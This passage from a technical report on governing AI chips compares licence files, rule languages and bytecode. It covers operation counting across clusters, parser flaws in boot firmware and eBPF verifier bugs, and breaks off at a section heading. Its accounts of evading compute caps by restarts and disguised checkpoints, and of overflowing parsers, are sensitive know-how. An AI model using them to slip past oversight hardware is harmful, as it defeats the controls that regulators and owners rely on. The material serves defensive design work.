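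On Demand is reasonable evidence that a mass-market processor can take signed parameter files, but weak evidence about licensing by governments, because a dissatisfied customer could buy another chip. Many customers objected, mainly to paying for circuits already in a processor they had bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. TechSpot reported that Intel archived the project's code repository on 10 November 2025, and Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Ansari reports that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared On Demand with its own licensing proposal, under which an unlicensed GPU would fall back to 1% of its performance. Owners of such GPUs would have the same complaint as Intel's customers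 and would be less able to switch to another chip.

Parameter files can cover more than licences. If the firmware already tests cluster size and checks communication partners against an approved list, the signers can set the size limit and the list in the same file. But each field has a fixed meaning, so the signers can raise the limit from 16 chips to 32 but can't make it apply only to chips that talk to unlisted partners, unless engineers built that option into the firmware.

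### Preset tests and small languages

A table of preset predicates removes some of that rigidity. Each row specifies an input, a test and a parameter, and the chip acts when all the rows of a rule match. The rule that confines weights to approved devices becomes two rows, "model total at least 10^25" and "recipient not on the list", with the action "refuse to send". The signers could also express the reporting band in MIRI's draft treaty this way (at least 10^22, less than 10^24, report), even if nobody had planned for bands when the chip was made.

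The format is still small enough to test thoroughly. Ten inputs and four tests make forty pairs, and engineers can try them all before the chip ships. The evaluator reads the rows once, so its running time depends almost entirely on the number of rows and the length of the lists. The format adds one new source of error, because two rules may match at once and require different actions. The designers have to decide which action takes precedence, and the signers have to remember that decision.

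A restricted decision language adds arithmetic and nested conditions but has no loops. Signers could use it to weight each operation by the bit width of its numbers, which would account for chips that run several times faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. They could also write a training limit that falls to a third of its value each year, to keep pace with better training methods. Sending a new number every quarter would have the same effect while the signers keep agreeing, but the formula would keep lowering the limit even if they stopped. The language would also allow a crude version of the workload ban, using a weighted score of power draw, memory traffic and similar measurements with a cut-off.

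The evaluator needs integers wider than 64 bits to hold 10^26, because an unsigned 64-bit integer can't exceed about 1.8 × 10^19. Once signers can multiply measurements together, some product will eventually be too large for any fixed width. If the evaluator wraps around to zero on overflow, as many processors do by default, it can treat a very large total as a small one. The designers need to define a safe result for overflow and for division by zero.

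### General-purpose code

*Bytecode* is a compact list of instructions for an imaginary processor, which a program on the real one carries out. It can express any rule that a computer can compute within its limits of time and memory. Signers who can replace the firmware have the same freedom and can also rewrite the evaluator.

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for flexHEG, the first of which is the ability to run general-purpose logic. They describe four ways of using this ability to check a workload, and these need very different amounts of code on the chip.

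*Logging* needs the least. The hardware records hashes (short fingerprints) of the accelerator's memory at random moments. The developer later gives auditors the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The auditors make the judgement, which takes a lot of skilled time and reveals the developer's secrets to them.

*Scanning* tries to classify the developer's software from the outside without changing it, which leaves it open to the same kind of evasion as Nvidia's mining limiter. Keeping the classifier secret would help, but secrecy is hard to maintain against states and fits badly with an agreement whose members want to inspect the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model running on the device could review the logs. That would put a neural network, which nobody can audit line by line, inside the TCB.

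Under *declaration*, the developer must state each operation, for example a multiplication of two particular blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor then recomputes a random part of the result and checks that the two match. To check one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power. A complete log would soon become unmanageable. If each accelerator made ten one-kilobyte declarations a second, 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte to the log every second, so the chips would have to summarise as they went.

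A *framework* lets developers use the accelerator only through an approved library that omits some forbidden operations. Adapting PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, would save effort but bring in a lot of code that its programmers didn't design to withstand attack.

Petrie and Aarne favour declaration, with each operation logged as it happens. This is partly because Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding, from a program's text alone, what the program will do. A log of what ran avoids that difficulty. They estimate about 20 person-years for the description language and the system that checks it, four more to translate existing software, and between four and more than ten for the rules.

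David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the flexHEG proposal, has made the most ambitious case for flexibility. In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) proposed policies that the signers could replace "every 10 minutes maybe", so that chips could respond to an AI catastrophe in progress. Some of his examples need a rich format. One policy would require a large training run that uses biological sequence data to pass safety tests before anyone could extract the weights. Another would have governments issue 50,000 tradeable permits for running advanced AI agents, like taxi medallions, and cap the number of agents worldwide at that total. He also wanted updates that permanently narrow what later updates can do, so that governments could credibly promise not to restrict certain things.

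The ten-minute target is hard to meet with the richer examples, because signers can check a changed number in that time but can't audit a new program. In an emergency they would mostly want "stop" or "lower the limit", and both fit in a parameter file. Permanent promises are also easier to enforce with numbers, because a chip can reject any future limit below a promised minimum by comparing two values. If the new policy is an arbitrary program, the chip has to determine whether that program could ever break the promise, which Rice's theorem rules out in general.

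A more general argument for flexibility, which doesn't depend on speed, is that nobody yet knows which rules governments will want. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that mechanisms governments can adapt later are therefore worth more. This is a good reason to want chips that can change, but it doesn't settle whether the rule language or the measurements the rules use should be easy to change.

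### Counting operations across many chips

The cap on training runs above 10^26 operations is a useful case, because the rule itself is trivial and the measurement isn't. Petrie and Aarne worked out a way to take it on a cluster where each accelerator has a guarantee processor on its data path:

1. The operator turns every accelerator off and on again, leaving it off long enough for its memory to clear.
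2. Each guarantee processor creates a new session ID and sets its own operation count to zero. It adds to that count as its accelerator works.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log, with the ID and count of every source that has contributed so far.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any source that is new to it. For a source already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

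A single running total would be simpler, but it counts some operations more than once. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000. If they keep passing data back and forth without doing any more work, each adding the other's total to its own, the count reaches 233,000 by the tenth message. Chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly, so a lawful run would hit the cap almost at once.

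Keeping the larger total instead of adding would undercount, because B would record 2,000 and omit its own 1,000. With separate entries, A's log stays at "A: 2,000, B: 1,000" no matter how many times the message circulates.

The log stays fairly small. Each source takes 28 bytes, 16 for its ID and 12 for a count that can reach almost 8 × 10^28. A million sources therefore need about 30 megabytes, which the designers consider minor beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. When data leaves the cluster, a signed copy of the log goes with it, so that someone can later combine two pieces of work without counting their shared history twice.

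Two loopholes need extra safeguards. An accelerator might keep working on data after sending the log that describes it, so the guarantee processor includes an allowance for operations still to come and halts the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. More seriously, a developer could save a half-trained model, restart the cluster and bring the model back in disguised as ordinary training data. The guarantee processors would log the amount and hash of all outside data, which would have to wait unless an auditor confirmed that it was what the developer claimed. With a cap of 10^26 and a three-month wait, Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10^27 by repeated restarts would take at least thirty months.

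Finally, the evaluator adds up the log and checks whether the sum is less than 10^26, a limit stored as one number in a parameter file. Everything else the protocol adds to the TCB handles the input, so a fixed circuit would need it too. This includes a reader for messages of up to 30 megabytes from other machines, which is an attractive target for attackers. The TCB can also grow entirely because of the rule language. A chip with a full bytecode engine and no input except a clock would need an interpreter and a program checker, but they would only let it enforce more elaborate schedules.

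Of the 26 rule changes counted earlier, a parameter file would have accommodated eight, a table of preset predicates nine, and a small decision language ten. Bytecode that receives only finished measurements would have accommodated no more than ten.

General code that can read the accelerator's memory and traffic can take new measurements as well as apply new tests. In principle it could have supplied the five missing inputs, such as the running total for a model or its pretraining loss, and brought the count to fifteen. So the best argument for a programmable engine is that signers could update the measuring code. But a bug in that code could expose the owner's models, and US rules required only three new inputs in more than four years. At that pace, the signers could put each new measurement into a firmware release and audit the whole release, while changing numbers and simple conditions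 through a much smaller format. That arrangement would rule out Dalrymple's emergency programs but still allow an emergency stop.

### Letting the signers refuse

One argument for stopping at the fixed counter is that, as Petrie observes, regulators who learn of a dangerous development can withhold new licences. The chip needs no information about the reason, so this works even for the eleven changes that depend on facts outside the chip.

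A counter can even limit training runs if the licences are small enough. An owner with 100,000 chips cannot exceed 10^26 operations on unspent allowances if each chip holds less than 10^21, which is about twelve days' work at 10^15 operations a second. With a million chips, the allowance shrinks to about 28 hours' work. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie would have chips attest that they have used up their old licences before the regulator sends more.

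The counter's weakness is that it can't help the signers decide, at renewal, whether the last twelve days of work were part of the same forbidden run. They can ask the owner, send auditors, or rely on a signed operation log from the chips, but the log requires the complicated measuring code again. A bug in that code is less dangerous here, though, because it can't unlock the chip directly. It may produce a false report that leads the signers to grant a licence, but inspectors have a chance of noticing that the report doesn't match the electricity bill.

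Proposals for international agreements already rely more often on human inspectors than on mechanisms in the chip. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification on the chip and only three include offline licensing through firmware. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, explicitly divides the work between the chip and people. A signed licence states a model, a budget, a period and a policy, and a programmable layer on the chip sets a maximum that no licence can exceed. People off the chip judge whether an agent has caused harm, and whoever holds the signing key becomes a trusted party.

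Moving the judgement off the chip keeps it in the trusted computing base but replaces code, which the parties can at least inspect in advance, with officials who may be slow, mistaken or under political pressure. Refusal is also a blunt response. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing AI work selectively, because a complete shutdown would also disrupt other workloads on the same system.

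Rival governments may worry more about the officials who sign licences. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that concentrates the power to disable chips in one place. Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that their hardware will stop only under policies that everyone can see. A bare licence counter can't offer that, because a signer can withhold a licence without a reason. Even if each licence needs signatures from any three of five governments, three that do not sign will halt every chip when the current licences run out. If the rule is stored on the chip and has no expiry date, the same three governments can block changes to it, but the chips keep working.

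## Designing the file format and its parser

A signed parameter file reaches the chip as a string of bytes. Before the chip can apply any rule, a *parser* must work out which bytes are the limit, which are the chip's ID and which are the signature. Every format above the fixed counter needs a parser, and because anybody may have sent the bytes, it is usually the first part of the trusted computing base that a remote attacker can reach.

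The signature check only partly protects the parser, because the chip must parse some of the message before it can verify it. The chip has to find the signature, find the bytes the signature covers, and often read which algorithm the sender used.

### How a message corrupts the program that reads it

Most firmware is written in C, a language that lets a program write past the end of the memory it has set aside. Suppose a parser reserves 256 bytes for a name, and the message has a *length field* that gives the name's length as 300 bytes. If the parser doesn't check that the name fits, it copies all 300 bytes and overwrites whatever lies next in memory, an error called a *buffer overflow*. The overwritten memory may include the address of the code the processor will run next, so a sender who chooses the extra bytes carefully can take control.

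A length check can still fail if the arithmetic goes wrong. A program that adds a 20-byte header to a stated length of 4,294,967,290 in 32-bit arithmetic gets 14, reserves 14 bytes, and then copies about four billion bytes. A program that treats a length as a signed number may read a huge value as negative, which passes any upper-limit check.

Nesting adds two more ways to fail. An inner element's stated length may exceed that of the element containing it, and a parser that calls itself once per level can run out of memory if the sender nests deeply enough. Code that assumes an optional field is present may read leftover memory when the field is absent. Ten optional fields allow 1,024 layouts, and programmers rarely test them all.

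### Boot firmware from 2020 to 2026

Boot firmware is a close comparison for a governed chip because it also runs first, has nearly unlimited power over the machine, and relies on signatures.

| Disclosed | Flaws | What the trusted code was reading | Affected software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, BootHole | 1, plus related flaws | A configuration file | GRUB2 |
| 2023, LogoFAIL | A set, in several image libraries | Start-up logos | Firmware from AMI, Insyde and Phoenix |
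| 2024, PixieFail | 9 | Network messages | EDK II and firmware derived from it |
| 2025, Microsoft's AI search | 20 | Mostly file systems | GRUB2 (11), U-Boot and Barebox (9) |
| 2026, CVE-2026-97631 | 1 | Network error messages | EDK II and firmware derived from it |

GRUB2 is the program that starts most Linux systems. Secure Boot checks its signature, but GRUB2 then reads an unsigned configuration file. In 2020 the security firm Eclypsium found that an over-long word in this file overflowed a buffer and let an attacker run any code during start-up, even with Secure Boot on (CERT/CC, *GRUB2 bootloader is vulnerable to buffer overflow*, 2020). The parser detected the over-long word and called an error routine that should have stopped the program. GRUB2's version of the routine only printed a message and returned, so the parser went on copying the word into the buffer.

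Changing the configuration file leaves the signed programs intact, as Johnston noted in *BootHole* (2020), so every signature check still passes. Kiper, Burmashev and colleagues, who maintain GRUB2 at Oracle, report in *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713, a.k.a. the GRUB2 "BootHole"* that the repair involved around 100 people from 18 companies. Eclypsium's *Boothole How it Started How Its Going* (2021) lists later GRUB2 flaws, two of which came from what the configuration language allows, not from parsing errors. The language includes commands that load hardware tables and remove ranges of memory, and GRUB2 still ran them under Secure Boot.

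The LogoFAIL vulnerabilities were in the firmware code that reads the picture a computer shows while it starts. Many manufacturers let the owner replace this picture, so the firmware contains image parsers. The security firm Binarly counted six image formats in its *LogoFAIL* slides, read by third-party C code with no defences against memory errors. One cause was a signedness error in the image's height and width, according to WA SOC's *LogoFAIL attack can install UEFI bootkits through bootup logos* (2023), an advisory from the government of Western Australia. Some machines with a faulty parser were safe even without a fix, because an attacker could not supply the image. Dell protected the logo file against changes, and Apple built its logos into the firmware, according to Petri's *LogoFAIL Attack Exploits UEFI Logos, Posing Risks to Enterprise and Consumer Devices*.

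PixieFail matters more for AI clusters, because data centres often start their servers over the network. Quarkslab's *PixieFAIL* describes nine flaws in the network code of EDK II, the open-source code from which most manufacturers build their firmware. HotHardware's *Devs Scramble To Fix Nine PixieFAIL Firmware Security Flaws* lists Arm, Insyde, Intel, AMI, Phoenix and Microsoft among the companies affected. SecurityWeek reported that Quarkslab found all nine flaws in what Quarkslab called a "cursory inspection".

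That inspection missed a worse flaw in the same package. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic separately found that an overlong error message sent during network boot overflows a fixed-size buffer. Google's researchers used the flaw in the laboratory to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still enabled, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). The faulty length calculation dates from April 2008. Maintainers had revised the code four times, and auditors and automated testing had missed the error, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026). The package had not had a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

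Google's system found the flaw in May and Anthropic's found it in early September, so a well-equipped attacker could presumably have found it too. Microsoft had already used its Security Copilot to look for flaws in three boot programs, concentrating on file systems, and estimated that the tool saved about a week of work. Years without a reported bug are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they used to be, but a chip maker can run the same search before shipping.

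In BootHole, LogoFAIL and the network flaws, a program that had passed its signature check then trusted unsigned data. These cases can't give a failure rate for a guarantee processor's parser, because nobody counts the boot parsers that turned out to be sound, and the processor would run newer and smaller code. But they understate the danger in one respect. Exploiting BootHole requires administrator rights, which advisories usually treat as a mitigating factor. The owner of a governed chip already has those rights and also controls the network the chip boots from.

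### Recognise the whole message before acting on it

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and Anna Shubina connected failures like these to formal language theory in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011). In later work, Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and others criticised scattering input checks through the code that uses the input, which lets a program act on part of a message before a check fails.

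*Language-theoretic security* treats the set of valid messages as a language with a grammar. Designers write the grammar down first. A *recogniser* then reads the entire message and accepts or rejects it, and no other code processes the contents until the recogniser has accepted it. Designers should use the simplest kind of grammar that can describe the messages.

The linguist Noam Chomsky set out the usual ranking of grammars in the 1950s. Each class in this table contains the ones above it.

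| Class | Memory the recogniser needs | Example | Can one procedure always tell whether two grammars accept the same messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount | A 128-byte record | Yes |
| Context-free | A stack, which grows with nesting | Conditions nested to any depth | Only for the deterministic subclass |
| Context-sensitive | Space in proportion to the message | A length of any size, then that many bytes | No |
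| Unrestricted | No limit | All programs that eventually stop | No |

One recommendation is to keep the format within the regular or deterministic context-free classes. Length fields fit awkwardly into this classification. If the format caps the length, the set of valid messages is finite and therefore regular, but the recogniser still has to do the length arithmetic, where programmers make mistakes.

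The last column matters whenever two programs read the same message. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman, 2010), a study of the certificates that identify websites, showed that an issuing authority could read a request as naming one site while some browsers read the resulting certificate as naming another. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) cites a similar 2025 flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, in which two layers of software read a web address differently and an outsider could skip the login.

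Rival governments that sign rules for a chip will probably each want their own program to display them, since none would trust a viewer written by a rival. The format will then have several parsers from the start. If the format allows a field to appear twice, one viewer might show the first copy while the chip obeys the second, and a government would sign a limit it had never seen.

Researchers can measure how often independent parsers disagree. ASN.1, a notation from the telecommunications industry, describes both web certificates and 5G messages, and vulnerability databases list more than 100 flaws in software that handles it. In *VUPER*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven parsers for one of its compact encodings, four of them commercial, against a parser they had proved correct. They found 20 kinds of inconsistency, including corrupted values and failures to enforce limits, and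 used some of them to build four working attacks on open-source phone-network software.

### One licence in two encodings

Petrie's four-field firmware licence fits in 128 bytes, with a version number and some spare room added.

| Bytes | Field |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Version |
| 4–19 | Chip ID |
| 20–27 | Serial number |
| 28–35 | Allowance |
| 36–63 | Spare, all zero |
| 64–127 | Signature over bytes 0–63 |

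The nested alternative follows the style of web certificates. Each element starts with a type and a length. An outer container holds the licence body, the name of the signature algorithm and the signature. The body holds the version, chip ID, serial number and allowance, followed by an optional list of extensions. An extension has an identifier, an optional flag that marks it as critical, and a value. With one extension, the file has 13 elements and therefore 13 length fields.

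| Decision the parser has to make | Fixed record | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Is each element of the expected type? | 0 | 13 |
| Is each length in the permitted form? | 0 | 13 |
| Does each element end within its container? | 1 (total of 128 bytes) | 13 |
| Do the contents fill each container exactly? | 0 | 4 |
| Is each integer in its shortest form, and small enough? | 0 | 6 |
| Are the chip ID and signature the right size? | 0 | 2 |
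| Which optional parts are present, and does the chip understand them? | 0 | 5 |
| Does the chip know the signature algorithm? | 0 | 1 |
| Are the spare bytes zero? | 1 | 0 |
| Are the signature, version, chip ID, serial number and allowance acceptable? | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 62 |

Another programmer might count 50 or 80 decisions in the nested version. Either way, a second extension would add 17 more, and the count excludes the contents of the extension's value.

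To find the signature in the nested file, the chip must make 15 of those decisions on bytes that anybody could have sent. With the fixed record it makes one, checking that it has received 128 bytes. Only someone who can produce a valid signature can reach the nested file's remaining decisions, but that includes a rogue signer.

The signature also doesn't cover the nested file's outer layer. If the parser accepts a length encoded in more bytes than necessary, anyone can make a second file with different bytes but the same valid licence. A chip that records used licences by a hash of the whole file would accept both. Formats that allow exactly one encoding of each message are *non-malleable*. A fixed record has this property if the chip rejects any record whose spare bytes are not zero and the signature scheme allows only one valid form of each signature.

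### Parsers that come with a proof

Programmers can generate the parser from a description of the format instead of writing it by hand. EverParse, a tool that researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere introduced in 2019, generates C code from such a description, with a machine-checked proof that the code accepts exactly the messages that fit the description, never reads outside the message and always finishes.

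Iammongkol and colleagues used it for access rules in a network gateway, which resemble the simpler rules for a chip. Their parser reads a 75-byte record that holds eight rules and the request, and accepts the record only if some rule permits the request. Empty rule slots contain a reserved value that no request can match, so a blank table refuses every request. A 245-line description produced about 4,000 lines of C. The proof took 19 seconds, and a decision takes at most 17 nanoseconds. Signers could change the contents of such rules without a new proof, because the original proof covers every value the bytes can take.

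The memory needed for the proof rises quickly with the number of rules. Proving eight rules in one record took 1.3 gigabytes, sixteen took about 7, and 32 exhausted a 24-gigabyte machine. Proving the rules in groups of eight solved this, and 512 rules took about 17 minutes, but the code that combines the groups has no proof. The deployed version also relies on a short hand-written routine that copies fields into the record. If it put a field in the wrong place, the proved code would check the wrong bytes. BootHole was a failure of this kind, since GRUB2 generated part of its parser with a standard tool but supplied its own error routine, which was faulty.

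Nested formats are harder, and a chip may need one even if its licences are fixed, because standard protocols for signed boot reports use them. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) extends EverParse to CBOR, a compact nested format, and to the language that describes particular CBOR messages. The parser uses a constant amount of stack memory, however deep the nesting. The libraries contain nearly 69,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs, which take about 45 minutes to check on 24 processor cores. Other developers can reuse them by writing only a description of their own messages.

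The proved code was slower than an ordinary library at reading simple records (3.3 microseconds against 1.9) but about twice as fast at looking up entries in a large table. Parsing speed hardly matters for licences, because parsing a signed CBOR message took 2.4 microseconds, while checking its signature with a standard cryptographic library took nearly 100. Writing the formal description also exposed two places where the signing standard's schema disagreed with its prose, and independent programmers could have interpreted them differently.

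Zhou and colleagues' formally verified parser is about four times slower than C libraries, and they intend it mainly as a reference for testing other parsers. Testing existing firmware against it may be the cheapest way to use it for a chip maker that can't easily replace that firmware.

### Changing a fixed layout

The main objection to fixed records is that they can't evolve. Phone networks have to work with handsets of many ages, so about 500 of the 2,500 message types in one 5G protocol contain markers where later versions may add fields. An older phone skips any fields it doesn't recognise. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an old receiver reads a 33-bit message and would re-encode it as 8 bits, because it has dropped everything new.

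A chip that skips a new field may miss a restriction, which is more serious than a phone missing a new feature. The critical flag in the nested licence is meant to prevent this by making the chip reject the file if it doesn't understand the extension. However, the flag adds more decisions to the parser.

Versioned fixed records handle the same problem more simply. The first four bytes select one of a few complete layouts, and the chip rejects any version it doesn't support. Through attestation, signers can learn which firmware a chip runs and send it a record it can read. New layouts need new firmware, but this would seldom cause an extra release. Most of the past rule changes that a chip could have followed needed either new values alone or new measurements, which require new firmware anyway. Lists can often have a fixed size too. For example, a list with one bit for every country fits in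 32 bytes.

Under this scheme, signers may have to prepare the same rule in several versions. The parser for every old layout a chip still accepts also stays in the trusted computing base, so an attacker can choose the layout with the weakest parser. Boot firmware has the same problem. In July 2026, ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified eleven old Microsoft-signed boot programs, with flaws up to a decade old, that most machines still accepted because nobody had revoked them. A chip therefore needs a minimum version number that signers can raise and owners can't lower.

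## Checking rule programs before they run: the record of eBPF

If a chip accepts only parameter records, the worst a well-formed record can do is set a bad limit. A rule program can pass every parsing and signature check and still read memory it should not access, or never finish. A chip that accepts programs therefore needs a program checker, which becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Linux has the longest public record of using such a checker. Its *eBPF* feature (originally short for extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets people load small programs into the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the rest of the machine. Companies use eBPF to filter and balance network traffic, monitor performance and enforce security policies.

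### From source code to the kernel

An eBPF program goes through four stages:

1. A compiler turns the programmer's C or Rust into bytecode.
2. The *eBPF verifier*, which is part of the kernel, inspects the bytecode and accepts or rejects it.
3. A second compiler inside the kernel translates the accepted bytecode into the processor's own instructions.
4. The program runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet. It can call *helper functions*, which are kernel routines that do things the program may not do directly, and it keeps data in tables known as *maps*.

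Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, describe what can go wrong at each stage inside the kernel. The verifier can misjudge a program, the compiler can change the meaning of a correctly verified program, and the *runtime* (the helpers, the maps and the kernel code around them) can mishandle real data while a correct program runs. Verifier mistakes are especially dangerous. According to Lim and Han (2024), in *SafeBPF*, an accepted program shares the kernel's memory and Linux does not check its memory accesses again as it runs, so one bad program can expose the whole machine.

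### Ranges and known bits

The verifier can't try every possible input, so it steps through the program along each path. For every *register*, a slot that holds one number, it keeps a description that covers all the values the register could hold at that point.

*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) sets out the five descriptions the verifier keeps of each register. Four are ranges, with one signed and one unsigned range for the full 64 bits and another such pair for the lower 32 bits. The fifth marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown.

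Suppose a register holds a value between 5 and 15. If the program adds 10, the range becomes 15 to 25. If the program instead tests whether the value is above 10, the range narrows to 11 to 15 on the path where the test is true. Known bits can narrow a range further. A value with the bit pattern 01x0, where x is unknown, can only be 4 or 6, so a range of 2 to 6 shrinks to 4 to 6.

A program checker is *sound* if it never accepts a program that breaks the property it checks, and *precise* if it rejects few programs that respect that property. Rice's theorem implies that a sound checker for general programs must reject some safe programs.

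*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that records two lists of running functions, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer. The first call to a helper writes up to 800 bytes and returns the number it wrote, *u*. The second call starts at position *u* and may write at most 800 − *u* bytes. Whatever *u* is, the second write ends at or before *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800, so the program is safe.

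The verifier rejects the program. It records that *u* lies in [0, 800] and, separately, that 800 − *u* lies in [0, 800]. To find where the second write could end, it adds the two ranges and gets [0, 1600], which extends far past the end of the buffer. Both ranges are correct, but the verifier has no record that they came from the same number, so it allows for both values being 800 at once.

### Why the verifier keeps growing

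The programmer's first option is to rewrite the program until it passes, which is often frustrating. Cai and colleagues note that a small change that doesn't affect the program's meaning, even one made by the compiler, can lead to a rejection. The error message may not help much. According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), it marks the instruction where the verifier stopped, which can be far from where the verifier lost the information it needed.

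The other option is to ask the kernel's developers for a more precise verifier, and they have often provided one. A recent improvement was to how the verifier handles multiplication. When one of the numbers had an unknown bit, the old method ignored that this bit has the same value everywhere it is used. Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath (2026), in *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq*, replaced it with a method that computes the result for both possible values of the bit and then combines them. For 8-bit numbers, their method gives the best possible answer in 76% of cases, against 22% for the old one. Linux has used it since version 6.18, and it lets the verifier accept more valid programs. Edamana and colleagues also proved the method sound for numbers of any length, although the C code they verified differs slightly from the kernel's.

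Imprecision can also take a service down. Suppose the known bits fix a register at exactly 15, while its recorded range is still 0 to 15. The program tests whether the value is at most 10, which is always false. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it explored the impossible path and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. Combining that with the known bits produced a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. The verifier then discarded what it had recorded about the register and continued, and could reject the whole program because of code that would never run.

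Vishwanathan and colleagues report that contradictions of this kind led to bug reports for more than three years and needed patches in Linux versions from 5.19 to 7.1. In one case, valid programs belonging to Cilium, a widely used networking tool, failed to load after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost its connections. Earlier proofs of the verifier's soundness had missed the problem because they covered only the paths a program can really take. The team's repair detects the contradiction immediately and adds about 1.5% to the verification work.

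These checks take a growing amount of code. Lim, Han and Pasquier (2023), in *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing*, counted 7,306 lines in the verifier in March 2019 and 17,904 in April 2023. In April 2026 the verifier's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, called its main file "huge" and moved about 8,000 lines into separate files, according to *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/check_btf.c* (2026). The main file still had 20,000 lines, which brings the total to about 28,000, nearly four times the 2019 figure.

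Precision accounts for only part of the growth, since some of the new code supports new features and some closes gaps. Lim and colleagues distinguish between checks that nobody thought to include and checks that exist but contain mistakes. Early versions, for example, did not check whether certain memory addresses were properly aligned, so attackers could crash the machine. Adding the missing check solves that problem, but the new code may itself contain mistakes.

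A flaw disclosed in 2022 shows how a new feature can undermine an old check. Some helper functions return either a valid memory address or zero, and a program must test for zero before using the result. It must not do arithmetic on the result before that test, because the verifier's record would no longer match the real value. The verifier enforced this with a list of address types on which it banned arithmetic. In Linux 5.8, developers added a new type but left it off the list, so the verifier allowed arithmetic on it. Chen and colleagues explain that an attacker could use the mismatch to read and write arbitrary kernel memory. If the verifier had instead used a list of types on which arithmetic was allowed, the same oversight would have been harmless, because it would have rejected arithmetic on the new type until developers added it.

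Bugs in this sort of bookkeeping were still turning up in 2026. The Linux 7.1 release notes list fixes for several in the code that tracks when one register is a fixed distance from another. Developers added this tracking to make the verifier more precise, but a wrong distance gives it a wrong range, which can let unsafe programs through.

Elazar Gershuni and colleagues published PREVAIL, a separate checker that Microsoft uses for eBPF on Windows, in 2019. It tracks relationships between registers more generally. Cai and colleagues argue that doing this inside the Linux kernel would take too long and need much more code. Running a tool like PREVAIL outside the kernel avoids the delay, but the tool is still part of the trusted computing base if the kernel relies on its result.

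### Where the flaws were

Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025 and sorted them by component.

| Component | Flaws | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 1,851 | 67% | Two parts of the kernel each wait for a lock that the other holds, and the machine freezes |
| Verifier | 520 | 19% | The check for arithmetic on a possibly zero address omits a new type |
| Compiler inside the kernel | 222 | 8% | An extra instruction overwrites a correct result |
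| User-space tools | 172 | 6% | Memory errors in software that loads and inspects programs |

The rows add up to one less than the total. In another count from the same paper, which covers fewer flaws, the runtime accounts for 71% and the verifier for 17%, so the shares seem fairly stable.

The verifier's 520 flaws come to about one a week for ten years, but they include many bugs that nobody has shown to be exploitable, so the count doesn't measure how often somebody could have broken into Linux. Some 88% of the cases come from *commits*, individual changes to the kernel's code, that fixed a bug. Counting commits includes flaws that nobody ever announced, but it may count one flaw several times if developers fixed it in stages. Chen and colleagues found duplicates in 5% of a sample of 200 commits.

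Another bias probably makes the verifier look more reliable than it is. Developers fix the flaws they notice, and a runtime flaw often crashes or freezes the machine. A flaw that makes the verifier accept unsafe programs has no visible effect until somebody writes a program to exploit it. Security researchers, however, look for vulnerabilities on purpose. Lim and colleagues found 56 publicly catalogued eBPF vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2023, most of them in the verifier. Together, the two counts suggest that runtime flaws are more common, but that people trying to break into systems focus more on verifier flaws.

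The number of flaws in each part of eBPF was also roughly proportional to its amount of code. Chen and colleagues measured the main eBPF files in Linux 5.10, a version from 2020. The runtime had 64% of the kernel-side code and 71% of the kernel-side flaws, the verifier had 27% and 20%, and the compiler had 9% of each. The comparison is crude because it uses one version and one processor type to represent ten years of development.

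Ordinary testing found few of them. Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller, the standard tool for testing Linux with random inputs, on that version for 72 hours. It tried about 140 million test programs and reached 47% of the verifier's main file. It found three kinds of crash, all with the same cause in one part of the runtime, and nothing in the verifier or the compiler. The team had 514 flaws on record for that version. Syzkaller looks mainly for crashes, so it would rarely detect that the verifier had accepted a program it should have rejected.

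### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

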